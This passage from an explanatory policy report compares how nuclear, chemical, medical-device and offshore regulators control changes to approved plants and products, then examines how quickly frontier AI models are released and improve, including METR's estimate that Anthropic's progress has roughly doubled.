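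For Long Mott, the NRC also prepared a shorter environmental assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement, because it expected the project to have relatively little effect on its surroundings.

### Part 53 and the unfinished rules

The NRC wrote Part 50 around light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as their coolant. A company with a sodium-cooled or gas-cooled reactor had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for its design. Part 53, which the NRC (2026) announced on 25 March 2026 and published five days later, applies to any type of reactor. It relies more on analysis of each plant's risks than on requirements written for one technology. Part 53 is optional, so developers can still use Parts 50 and 52.

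Like the British chemical rules of 1984, a general standard of this kind can cover designs that did not exist when officials wrote it. The examiner still has to judge whether each new design meets it, which may take longer than checking the design against a list.

In the 2019 law, Congress ordered the NRC to write Part 53, and the NRC finished almost two years early. Executive Order 14300 also required a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported that officials said in March they were on target. By May, NRC chairman Ho Nieh had conceded that some final rules would be late, according to POWER Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation*.

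The table shows the status of the main rules as of early December 2026. The planned dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September.

| Subject of the rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Part 53, licensing for any type of reactor | Final, published 30 March 2026 |
| More flexible mandatory hearings | Final, in effect since 15 May 2026 |
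| Caps on fees | Final, in effect since 17 August 2026 |
| Use of government test data | Finalised in October 2026 |
| Faster contested hearings | Finalised in October 2026 |
| Narrower role for the advisory committee | Direct final rule, announced in November 2026 |
| Security requirements | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
| Licensing of very small "microreactors" | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |
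| Environmental reviews | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Radiation protection | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |

The NRC has finished several procedural changes, but many of the safety rules are still proposals. Patel (2026) writes in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that one of these proposals, the 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing, may be the most consequential in a generation.

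The NRC normally completes three to six rules a year, and each takes five to seven years. In May 2026 it was working on 33 at once and had moved staff from lower-priority work to help. Public comments and the White House review added time, and the NRC missed the president's deadline, but it is still revising its rules very quickly by its usual standards.

### Does a faster review miss things?

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argues that the NRC is sacrificing safety to meet political deadlines. Its statement on Kemmerer, *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor*, attributes the early safety evaluation to pressure from Congress and the White House.

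Lyman (2026), the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues in *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign* that the NRC met its timetable for the Long Mott permit only by postponing critical safety questions. The main one is whether the plant needs a containment structure, a strong barrier around the reactor that would hold in radioactive material if the fuel were damaged. The approved design has none and relies almost entirely on the fuel to retain the material. Lyman says nobody has demonstrated that the fuel can do this in a severe accident.

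Two-step licensing has always allowed some questions to wait until the operating licence, and the NRC also left questions open at the end of NuScale's six-year review, so postponement alone is not evidence of haste. Lyman's objection is stronger because adding a containment structure to a finished plant would be far harder and more expensive than supplying a missing calculation after construction begins. Once the plant was built, the company would have a strong reason to argue that it did not need containment, and the regulator might find it harder to disagree.

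Nieh rejects the charge that the NRC puts speed first. "We will not issue a decision if it's not safe," Nieh told Reuters, adding that staff would take longer where they needed to. Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, also reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have compromised the NRC's political independence, partly by requiring it to submit regulatory changes to the White House. Nieh denied this and said the NRC still made its own regulatory decisions. When reporters asked whether the new rules were rushed, Nieh replied that much of the technical work behind them had been under way for more than a decade.

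There is not yet enough evidence to settle the dispute. The NRC has shown that it can finish reviews sooner, but the advanced reactors with construction permits from 2026 have not yet run, so they have no operating history from which to judge whether the reviewers missed anything.

### The ten-year review

An initial operating licence in the United States can last 40 years, and the operator may apply to renew it for up to 20 more. The renewal review focuses on how the operator will manage ageing equipment. Between initial licensing and renewal, operators update their safety analysis reports and change their plants under separate rules, while NRC inspectors monitor them.

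Britain also requires a regular reassessment of the whole plant, called a periodic safety review. A condition of every British nuclear site licence requires the operator to review and reassess its safety case periodically and systematically, and power station operators do this about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, recommends the same interval in its 2013 guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants*.

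An initial licensing decision mainly concerns whether a proposed plant meets the requirements in force at the time. In a periodic safety review, the operator compares an existing plant, which may have been designed decades ago, with current standards and identifies improvements that are reasonable to make. A plant can therefore comply fully with its licence and still need work.

The IAEA guide divides the review into 14 subjects. Some, such as the design and the accident analysis, would also appear in a licence application. Others depend on experience that a new plant does not have: the actual condition of its equipment, its safety record, and what its operator has learned from other plants and research. The operator also examines its management and safety culture, since staff cuts or a reorganisation could weaken safety even if the reactor does not change.

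At the end of the review, the operator considers all the findings together. The IAEA recommends regular reviews partly because the effects of modifications accumulate, and the French ministry gives the same reason for reviewing chemical sites. But small changes can build up for ten years between reactor reviews, compared with five years at chemical sites. The longer interval is easier to defend for a reactor, whose basic design stays the same for decades, than for an AI model that developers replace every few months.

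The NRC does not require reviews every ten years and has argued that its continuous oversight achieves the same result. Continuous oversight lets the regulator respond to a new danger at once instead of waiting for the next review. But an operator has less reason to look for improvements that nobody has yet demanded when there is no fixed date for comparing the whole plant with modern standards.

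## How can a plant or product change without a fresh approval?

No regulator could approve every replaced valve in a reactor or every software update in a medical device, but an approval would mean little if the company could then change whatever it liked. Regulators handle this in several ways. An American reactor operator judges many changes itself and tells the regulator afterwards. A European chemical company must give notice before making a significant change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve certain future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. On a British oil platform, the operator can't make an important change until the regulator accepts it.

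### What a reactor operator may decide alone

The American rule is section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 1962. Its current text, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function (what a piece of equipment is there to do), the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. New instructions for control room staff or a new calculation can therefore be a change, even if nobody touches the equipment.

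The operator first screens the proposed change. The NRC's guidance for inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), explains that a modification needs no further evaluation if it has no effect on safety functions, or only a good one. If the operator cannot rule out a harmful effect, it must evaluate the change further. Searching the final safety analysis report (FSAR) for the name of the part is not enough. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which introduced the present criteria, gives the example of a pump bearing. The FSAR may never mention the bearing, but it does describe what the pump must do, so an operator that fits a different bearing has to consider whether the pump will still do it.

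Next, the operator checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, the operating limits that form part of the licence. If it would, the operator needs a licence amendment, which the NRC must approve. Otherwise, the operator applies eight criteria and also needs an amendment if the change meets any of them.

Suppose a plant's operator wants to replace the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when instruments detect danger. The old system has four separate analogue channels, and any two can trigger a shutdown. The new one has four digital channels that all run the same software. The table shows how the operator might apply the criteria to this upgrade.

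| The operator needs an amendment if the change would... | The digital upgrade |
|---|---|
| make an accident in the FSAR more than minimally more frequent | Probably not, if the new system causes no more disturbances than the old one |
| make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely | Depends on how likely a software fault is to disable several channels |
| more than minimally worsen the consequences of an accident in the FSAR | No, if the new system reacts as fast as the FSAR assumes |
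| more than minimally worsen the consequences of an equipment malfunction in the FSAR | No for the loss of one channel, because the other three still work |
| make possible an accident of a type that the FSAR does not cover | No, if the system controls nothing else in the plant |
| make possible a malfunction of important safety equipment with a result that the FSAR does not cover | Yes, unless the operator can justify treating a shared software failure as too unlikely to count |
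| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel | No, if the limits stay the same and the plant still meets them |
| depart from a method of analysis that the FSAR describes | No, if the operator keeps the existing methods |

More reliable individual channels do not guarantee a more reliable system, because identical software can fail in the same way in every channel at once. Suppose each analogue channel fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, and the failures are independent. The system fails if at least three of the four channels fail, which has a probability of about 4 × (1/1,000)³, or four in a billion. If a software fault disables all four digital channels only once in every 100,000 times they are needed, the new system is still about 2,500 times as likely to fail. Real analogue channels can also share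 weaknesses, so the true difference would be smaller.

The operator may instead argue that a shared failure is sufficiently unlikely, based on the quality of the design, how the supplier developed the software, and its record in use. This argument relies heavily on judgement. According to Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026), operators had read earlier NRC guidance as ruling out the use of section 50.59 for reactor protection systems. In November 2026 the NRC said this reading was mistaken and proposed removing the wording that had caused it. The change would not guarantee that any particular upgrade qualifies under section 50.59. For example, if the new system tested itself automatically and the operator wanted to drop manual tests required by the technical specifications, the operator would still need an amendment.

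### Small increases and how they add up

Each criterion applies separately, so an operator cannot justify a change that makes an accident more likely by showing that the accident would do less harm. The operator must also evaluate each change on its own unless the changes depend on one another to work. Otherwise, it could combine a risky change with an unrelated improvement and present the two together as harmless.

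The NRC treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as "minimal" if it is no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit, and if the new dose stays within a guideline value for that type of accident. If the limit is 100 units and the current dose is 40, the gap is 60, so one change may add up to 6 units. If it adds all 6, the dose becomes 46 and the gap 54, so the next change may add up to 5.4.

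After *n* changes of the largest permitted size, the remaining gap is 60 × 0.9ⁿ. After seven, it is about 29 units, less than half the original gap, although each change was minimal. Under this formula the dose never reaches the limit, and the separate guideline value may stop the increases much earlier, but an operator could still use up much of the original margin without seeking approval.

There is no comparable formula for the frequency of accidents. The test in the inspection guidance is whether there is a "discernible, attributable increase", and the operator does not have to prove that an increase is impossible. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree about the same modification.

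### What the operator writes down

If the operator decides that it can make a change without NRC approval, it must keep a written evaluation explaining why. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, which may be decades later, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, the operator sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation.

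A change made just after one report may therefore go unreported for almost two years. But when the operator evaluates a new change, it must take account of everything it has altered since it last submitted an FSAR update. If it modified a cooling pump in January and wants to modify the pump's power supply in March, it must evaluate the second change against the plant with the modified pump.

The rule also covers tests and experiments that would use equipment outside its design basis or in ways that conflict with the FSAR. A plant can become unsafe during an unusual test even if it returns to normal afterwards. The rule covers temporary alterations too, but exempts most maintenance. An alteration that supports maintenance needs an evaluation only if the operator expects it to last more than 90 days while the reactor is producing power. Without that limit, a company could leave a temporary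 alteration in place for years without evaluating it.

Even a change that the NRC has demanded goes through the same evaluation. The 1999 rule gives the example of an operator that connects a new diesel generator to meet a requirement to cope with power cuts. The generator might solve that problem but make the plant's existing electrical equipment more likely to fail.

Complex modifications can take months or years, so operators wanted to start installing equipment before the NRC had approved its use. The NRC agreed that they could, as long as the installation and testing did not themselves require approval. The operator takes the financial risk, because it may have to alter or abandon equipment it has already paid for.

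### How plants drifted from their safety reports

All these evaluations compare a proposed change with the plant that the FSAR describes. They are much less useful if the real plant does not match that description.

In 1995 the NRC began to investigate Millstone Unit 1, a reactor in Connecticut. During refuelling, the operator had routinely moved all the fuel into a storage pool, although the licensing documents treated moving only part of it as normal. Freshly removed fuel gives off a lot of heat, so moving all of it puts more demand on the pool's cooling system. Thompson (1997), in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*, summarised the company's own explanation that the FSAR contained errors and omissions, and that staff did not fully understand how the licensing and design documents fitted together. The company's procedure for maintaining the FSAR was also faulty and would not have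 kept the document accurate even if staff had followed it precisely.

Other plants had the same problem as Millstone. The NRC (1996) surveyed refuelling at the country's 110 nuclear plants and found that 15 plants, at nine sites, might have departed from their licence commitments by unloading all their fuel. Most plants were consistent with their licences, and many of these also unloaded all their fuel, so the practice was not necessarily dangerous. The problem was that some operators' safety documents did not cover it.

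The operators of the 15 plants either updated their documents to match their practice or promised to do so before they next refuelled. This reversed the intended order, in which the operator evaluates a change before making it. Engineers call an unplanned departure from the FSAR a "de facto" change. A company cannot get prior approval for a change that has already happened, so the NRC treats the correction of the FSAR as the proposed change. If the difference between plant and document meets any of the eight criteria, the NRC must approve the correction before the company can close the matter.

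The NRC was partly responsible. Thompson, then its acting executive director for operations, reported that neither the NRC nor the industry had applied the FSAR update rule properly. New safety requirements had changed what some equipment needed to do, but the updates often left this out. FSARs also varied greatly in detail, especially between plants licensed before and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A modification might therefore be evaluated as a change at one plant but not at another, simply because the second plant's FSAR was vaguer.

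Thompson still judged the industry's operational safety to be good. The investigations found widespread errors in documents, and there is no sign in the report that these had caused an accident. But the errors removed a safeguard, because nobody could rely on the FSAR to identify a dangerous change.

The NRC told inspectors to read the relevant parts of the FSAR before each inspection and check them against the plant. It also required every operator to explain why it believed its plant matched its design documents, and it began a series of special design inspections. The budget of $4.5 million a year covered 12 of these inspections. At that rate, inspecting all 110 plants once would have taken about nine years, so the NRC could check only a selection.

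### Why the NRC rewrote the test

The investigations also drew attention to section 50.59 itself. Under the 1968 version, an operator needed approval if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read literally, this covered even a tiny increase. Operators used industry guidance first published in 1989. The NRC neither endorsed nor rejected this guidance because parts of it were inconsistent with the rule. Companies and inspectors then disagreed over whether particular changes had broken the law. When NRC staff published their own interpretation in 1997, many commenters strongly opposed it.

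The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1998), which proposed a new rule, explains that a very strict test for which changes need approval would make companies and officials spend their time on trivial changes. A loose test could let safety margins shrink without review, particularly when several changes combined. The NRC settled on "more than a minimal increase" as the threshold, so small increases need no approval but larger ones do.

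It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", which the old rule used for any change that needed approval. The evaluation decides only who should examine a change, but people had taken the term to mean that the change was unsafe. A very safe modification may need approval because it is new, and an operator must still make sure that a modification is safe when it doesn't need approval.

The 1999 rule, which set the present definition of a change, also limited when a company could switch its method of calculation without approval. Suppose a company calculates that the pressure in a building would reach 46 units in an accident, against a limit of 50, and wants to install equipment that would raise the result to 52. If it could first switch to a more favourable method, the result with the new equipment might be 47, and the company could say that it still met the limit. The rule therefore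 treats the method as part of the facility that the FSAR describes. A company needs approval for a different method unless the results are conservative or essentially the same, or the NRC has already approved the method for that use.

The rewrite made the test clearer, but a clearer test alone could not have prevented what happened at Millstone. The main failure there was that practice no longer matched the documents, and a company applies the criteria only after it notices that it is making a change.

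### Tests that use calculated risk

Section 50.59 suits plants whose designers worked from a fixed list of possible accidents. Designers of some newer reactors rely much more on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often different chains of failures would occur and how much harm they would do. The NRC now has a separate test for reactors licensed under Part 53, its new rules for any type of reactor. Those rules took effect on 29 April 2026.

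The Part 53 test, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Evaluating changes to facility as described in Final Safety Analysis Reports*, is mostly about whether a calculated risk crosses a line. The operator can make a change without an amendment only if the change:

- does not make a chain of events "risk significant" when it was not before, or push it past the plant's evaluation criteria;
- keeps the plant's overall risk within its target and leaves the approved way of measuring that risk unchanged;
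- does not reveal a new accident that the plant must be able to withstand, or more than minimally worsen the consequences of an existing one;
- does not weaken defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection, by more than a minimal amount;
- does not remove equipment from the highest safety class;
- keeps to the methods for analysing design-basis accidents in the FSAR, with exceptions similar to those in section 50.59.

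Part 53 gives the operator more freedom than section 50.59 where the risk is tiny. Suppose a change made a chain of failures five times as frequent, from once in 50 million years to once in 10 million. Under section 50.59, that could well be more than a minimal increase. Under Part 53, the operator might not need approval if the chain's risk stayed well below the relevant thresholds and the change met the other conditions.

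The overall risk target also gives some protection against small changes that add up. If the operator keeps its risk assessment current, it adds the risk of each new change to a total that includes the earlier ones. But an assessment cannot include a failure that the assessors did not think of. No commercial reactor has yet operated under Part 53, so nobody knows how well the test works in practice.

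On 11 June 2026, the NRC endorsed an alternative test for developers that use risk-based methods but apply for licences under the older rules. The Federal Register (2026) explains that the eight criteria may not readily apply to these plants, because their safety analysis depends more heavily on probabilities. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote the alternative test. To use it, an operator must ask the NRC for an exemption from section 50.59 and propose conditions for its licence.

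The NRC also wants to relax section 50.59 for everyone else. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes how the large licensing proposal of July 2026 would let operators use risk calculations to show that an increase is minimal. Patel reports that the measures would include the frequency of damage to the reactor core and of large, early releases of radioactive material. Operators would also have to consider safety margins and defence in depth. The method would be optional, and the existing safety analysis would remain in force.

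The proposal would also let an operator change some methods of calculation without approval if it had an NRC-approved programme for testing its models and measuring their uncertainty. At present, an operator may need an amendment just to use a more accurate computer model. The NRC would instead examine how the operator decides whether to trust a model, and would no longer have to examine each one. This would save time, but a weakness in the approved programme could affect every model tested under it.

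These proposals would let operators make more decisions themselves while the NRC is reducing its inspections. In March 2026 the NRC approved changes that would cut the hours of direct inspection at US plants by 38 per cent a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule*. It intends to concentrate on the most important risks, so oversight may fall by less than inspection hours do. But inspection is the main way for an outsider to discover that an operator has wrongly screened out a change. The operator's two-yearly report would not reveal the mistake, because it covers only changes the operator evaluated.

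### Approving a change in advance

The Seveso rule on modifications gives the authority earlier notice than section 50.59 does, but the operator need not wait for a decision. American medical device law lets the FDA examine a change before the manufacturer makes it.

The manufacturer of an authorised device normally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine-learning software, because its developer may want to retrain it whenever more data arrive. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a **predetermined change control plan** along with a device, which lets the manufacturer make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

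A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data it will use and the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

A hypothetical program marks possible tumours on lung scans from two brands of scanner, and its manufacturer expects to add a third. The manufacturer's plan might require the new version to detect at least 90 per cent of 200 tumours in scans from hospitals that supplied no training data. The plan would also limit the number of false alarms. The manufacturer can release the new version under the plan only if it passes, and would then tell users what has changed.

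A version that found 184 of the 200 tumours would score 92 per cent, but with a sample of that size its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 88 to 96 per cent. A plan could deal with this by requiring a larger test or by applying the pass mark to the bottom of the range. A plan that let each version be two percentage points worse than the last could also allow the detection rate to fall by ten points over five updates. Comparing every version with the one the FDA originally examined would prevent this.

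The FDA's guidance favours a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes might improve the software's accuracy, let it accept data from new equipment, or adapt it to a particular group of patients. They must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer of the lung program would need to make a new submission if it wanted the program to recommend treatment as well.

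The FDA requires a description in advance because it is deciding on the future version now, and it has to be satisfied that the device will still be safe and effective after the change. It can judge a proposal to add a third scanner because it knows what could go wrong and can ask for a test that would detect it. It can't do this for a proposal to "improve the software as opportunities arise", which names no specific change, so approving it would amount to trusting the manufacturer with any change at all.

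The approach therefore speeds up only the changes that the manufacturer has foreseen. Even a foreseen change can have an unexpected effect. Retraining the lung program for a new scanner might make it worse at finding a rare type of tumour, and a test that contained no such tumours would not reveal this. The manufacturer still has to monitor complaints and report serious problems, but by then patients may already have been harmed.

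By 2025 the FDA's public list contained more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had an authorised plan. Many of the devices predate the 2022 law, and a manufacturer that rarely updates its software has little reason to write a plan, so the low number does not show that the plans work badly. It does mean there is little experience of a device going through many updates under one.

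### Waiting for acceptance offshore

British offshore law gives the regulator the most control over each important change. Under the current (2015) regulations, the operator must keep the safety case for an oil or gas platform up to date. A revision that would make a "material change" to the safety case cannot take effect until the regulator has accepted it. The operator must send in the revised text, with the changes clearly marked, at least three months before the revision takes effect, unless the regulator allows a shorter period. A difficult review may take longer than three months.

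The regulations do not define a material change, but official guidance treats it as one that alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the safety case. Suppose an operator wants to connect a new well that would bring gas aboard at a much higher pressure. A leak could then cause a larger fire, and walls that protected the crew in the original analysis might no longer be strong enough. The operator would have to redo the analysis, submit the revised safety case and wait for the regulator to accept it. If the operator only replaced a pump with an equivalent model, it could update the safety case without the regulator's approval.

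As with a reactor, the operator first decides which changes are important enough to need acceptance, so the requirement does not protect against a change that the operator has misjudged or failed to notice. The regulator's inspectors may find the mistake later, when the equipment is already running. When the operator correctly identifies a material change, requiring acceptance protects the crew better than a system of notices, because the crew is not exposed to the new danger while officials are still studying it.

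Britain has relied more on this trigger over time. Operators once had to resubmit the whole safety case every three years. The 2005 regulations replaced that with a thorough review at least every five years, which the operator carries out and summarises for the regulator. The regulator could then spend less time rereading unchanged parts of the safety case.

The drawback is delay. A three-month wait matters little for a platform that may operate for 30 years, and the operator can often do other work in the meantime. It would matter far more for a product that its maker replaces every four months.

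The table lists the designs in order of how much the authority must do before a change takes effect.

| Design | Who decides whether a change needs approval | When the authority learns of the change | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors, section 50.59 | The operator, using eight criteria | Up to 24 months later if no approval is necessary; otherwise beforehand | Changes that the operator wrongly screens out, differences between the plant and its FSAR, and small increases that add up |
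| US reactors, Part 53 | The operator, mostly using calculated risks | As under section 50.59 | Dangers missing from the risk assessment |
| EU chemical sites, Seveso III | Nobody under the directive, which requires notice of significant changes but no approval | Before a significant change | Changes that the operator considers insignificant, and significant ones that go ahead before officials have examined them |
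| US medical devices with a predetermined change control plan | The FDA, when it approves the plan; the manufacturer then judges whether each update fits | When it examines the plan, usually with no new submission for each update | Harmful effects that the agreed tests do not measure |
| British offshore platforms | The operator decides whether a change is material; the regulator must accept it if so | At least three months before a material change, unless it agrees to less | Changes that the operator wrongly considers immaterial |

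## How fast do frontier AI models change?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model roughly every ten weeks. Google's main releases were further apart, but it updated one model twice without changing the name. Release dates are only a rough guide to how quickly a safety plan goes out of date, because some new models are barely more capable than the ones they replace, and what people can do with a model may change without a new release.

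### The releases

The table lists models that their developers presented in 2025 as their best, overall or for an important kind of work such as programming. It leaves out smaller and cheaper versions. The figures in brackets show the number of days since the company's previous entry.

| Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February | GPT-4.5, 27 February | Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental), 5 February |
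| Claude Opus 4, 22 May (87) | o3, 16 April (48) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March (48) |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August (75) | GPT-5, 7 August (113) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November (238) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September (55) | GPT-5.1, 12 November (97) | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November (56) | GPT-5.2, 11 December (29) | |
| **Median gap: 65.5 days** | **Median gap: 72.5 days** | **Median gap: 143 days** |

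Choosing which models to count takes some judgement. Google released improved versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May and 5 June, and counting them reduces its median gap between releases from 143 days to 45. With so few releases, adding or removing one can change the median a lot.

The medians cover only 2025, but the known dates for autumn 2026 suggest a similar pace. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It launched GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November, seven to eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

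Anthropic moved at least as fast. On 1 September, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests frontier models, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 came out in late September. Claude Fable 5.2 was in public use by 11 November, when *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) compared its answers with those of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI has since said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

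If the companies kept to their 2025 medians, the number of new models between one review and the next would be:

| Review interval | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 28 | 25 | 13 |
| One year | 5.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Six months | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

Counting Google's two updates would raise its five-year figure to 41. That is probably too high, because the median gap of 45 days barely reflects the long wait before Gemini 3 Pro. The average gap of about 72 days gives 26, close to the other two companies' figures.

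A plan that described only Anthropic's newest model at the time of each review would be up to date for about two months if it were reviewed every five years. If it were reviewed every six months, it would be up to date about a third of the time. A frontier framework should last longer because it covers models in general, but how much longer depends on how much each release adds.

### What a version number leaves out

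Some releases mainly make a model cheaper. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20 per cent less per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra. Rojas cites OpenAI's own results on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, where the new model scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost. A lower price can matter for safety because an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts, but a price cut is a different kind of change from a new ability.

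Other models improve a good deal under the same name. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The June version scored 1.81 and the October version 1.97, a difference of 0.16. The difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 was only 0.14, despite the new name.

The scale solves a practical problem with benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. A hard benchmark cannot distinguish between two weak models that both score zero, and an easy one cannot distinguish between two strong models that both score nearly 100 per cent. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together, with the formula:

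score = σ(α(C − D))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with ability on that benchmark. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 2, a model 0.55 units above the difficulty scores about 75 per cent, and a model 1.1 units above it scores about 90 per cent. The second 0.55-unit improvement adds fewer points than the first because there are fewer questions left to get right.

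On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's improvement is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the trend continued, a plan would be five such steps behind after five years, regardless of how many models companies released in that time.

Ho and colleagues also translated the scale into "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. By their formula, a model that scores 0.55 units higher has a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's measurements, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

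A single number hides differences between kinds of work. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that used images. These differences matter for safety plans because the plans address particular dangers. A model could improve only modestly overall and still become much better at finding security flaws.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

Ho and colleagues suggested that their method could detect a sudden acceleration in progress, and METR has since looked for one inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have clear criteria for success.

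According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

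The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI built on the method of Ho and colleagues. Anthropic added many private tests, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

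Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to public benchmarks than its competitors do. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, because Anthropic's researchers use the company's models to develop the next ones. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Lorica adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

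Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know more evidence exists but not how strong it is.

If the estimate of 1.9 is right, a plan that Anthropic reviews every year now has to cover about as much change as used to happen in two years. At the bottom of the range, 1.1, the difference would hardly matter. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so a review interval that suits the present pace might soon be too long.

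The acceleration has already made one safety document hard to interpret. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called a factor of two plausible in the private version of its risk report, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

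### Better software and the limits of loss

A developer can make a model more capable by using more computing power, known as "compute", or by using it better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress, which researchers also call algorithmic progress, as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Better training data and more efficient model designs can both reduce the compute needed.

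Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train into a model would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later, and less than a seven-thousandth of the original amount after five years. A plan that identified dangerous models by a fixed threshold of training compute would therefore miss more and more of them, even if nobody built a larger computer.

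Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains.

If compute progress does not speed up, software progress has to speed up by more than overall progress does. Suppose compute contributes one unit of progress a year and software contributes two. To double the total from three to six while compute still contributes one, software must contribute five, or 2.5 times as much. If the two had started out equal, software would have to contribute three times as much to double the total.

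Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches similar figures and then estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Research requires compute for experiments as well as labour, so doubling effective labour does not double output. In Cotra's simple model, effective labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or roughly four to nine times, and perhaps ten by now. Anthropic staff have informally reported about 12. These calculations depend heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

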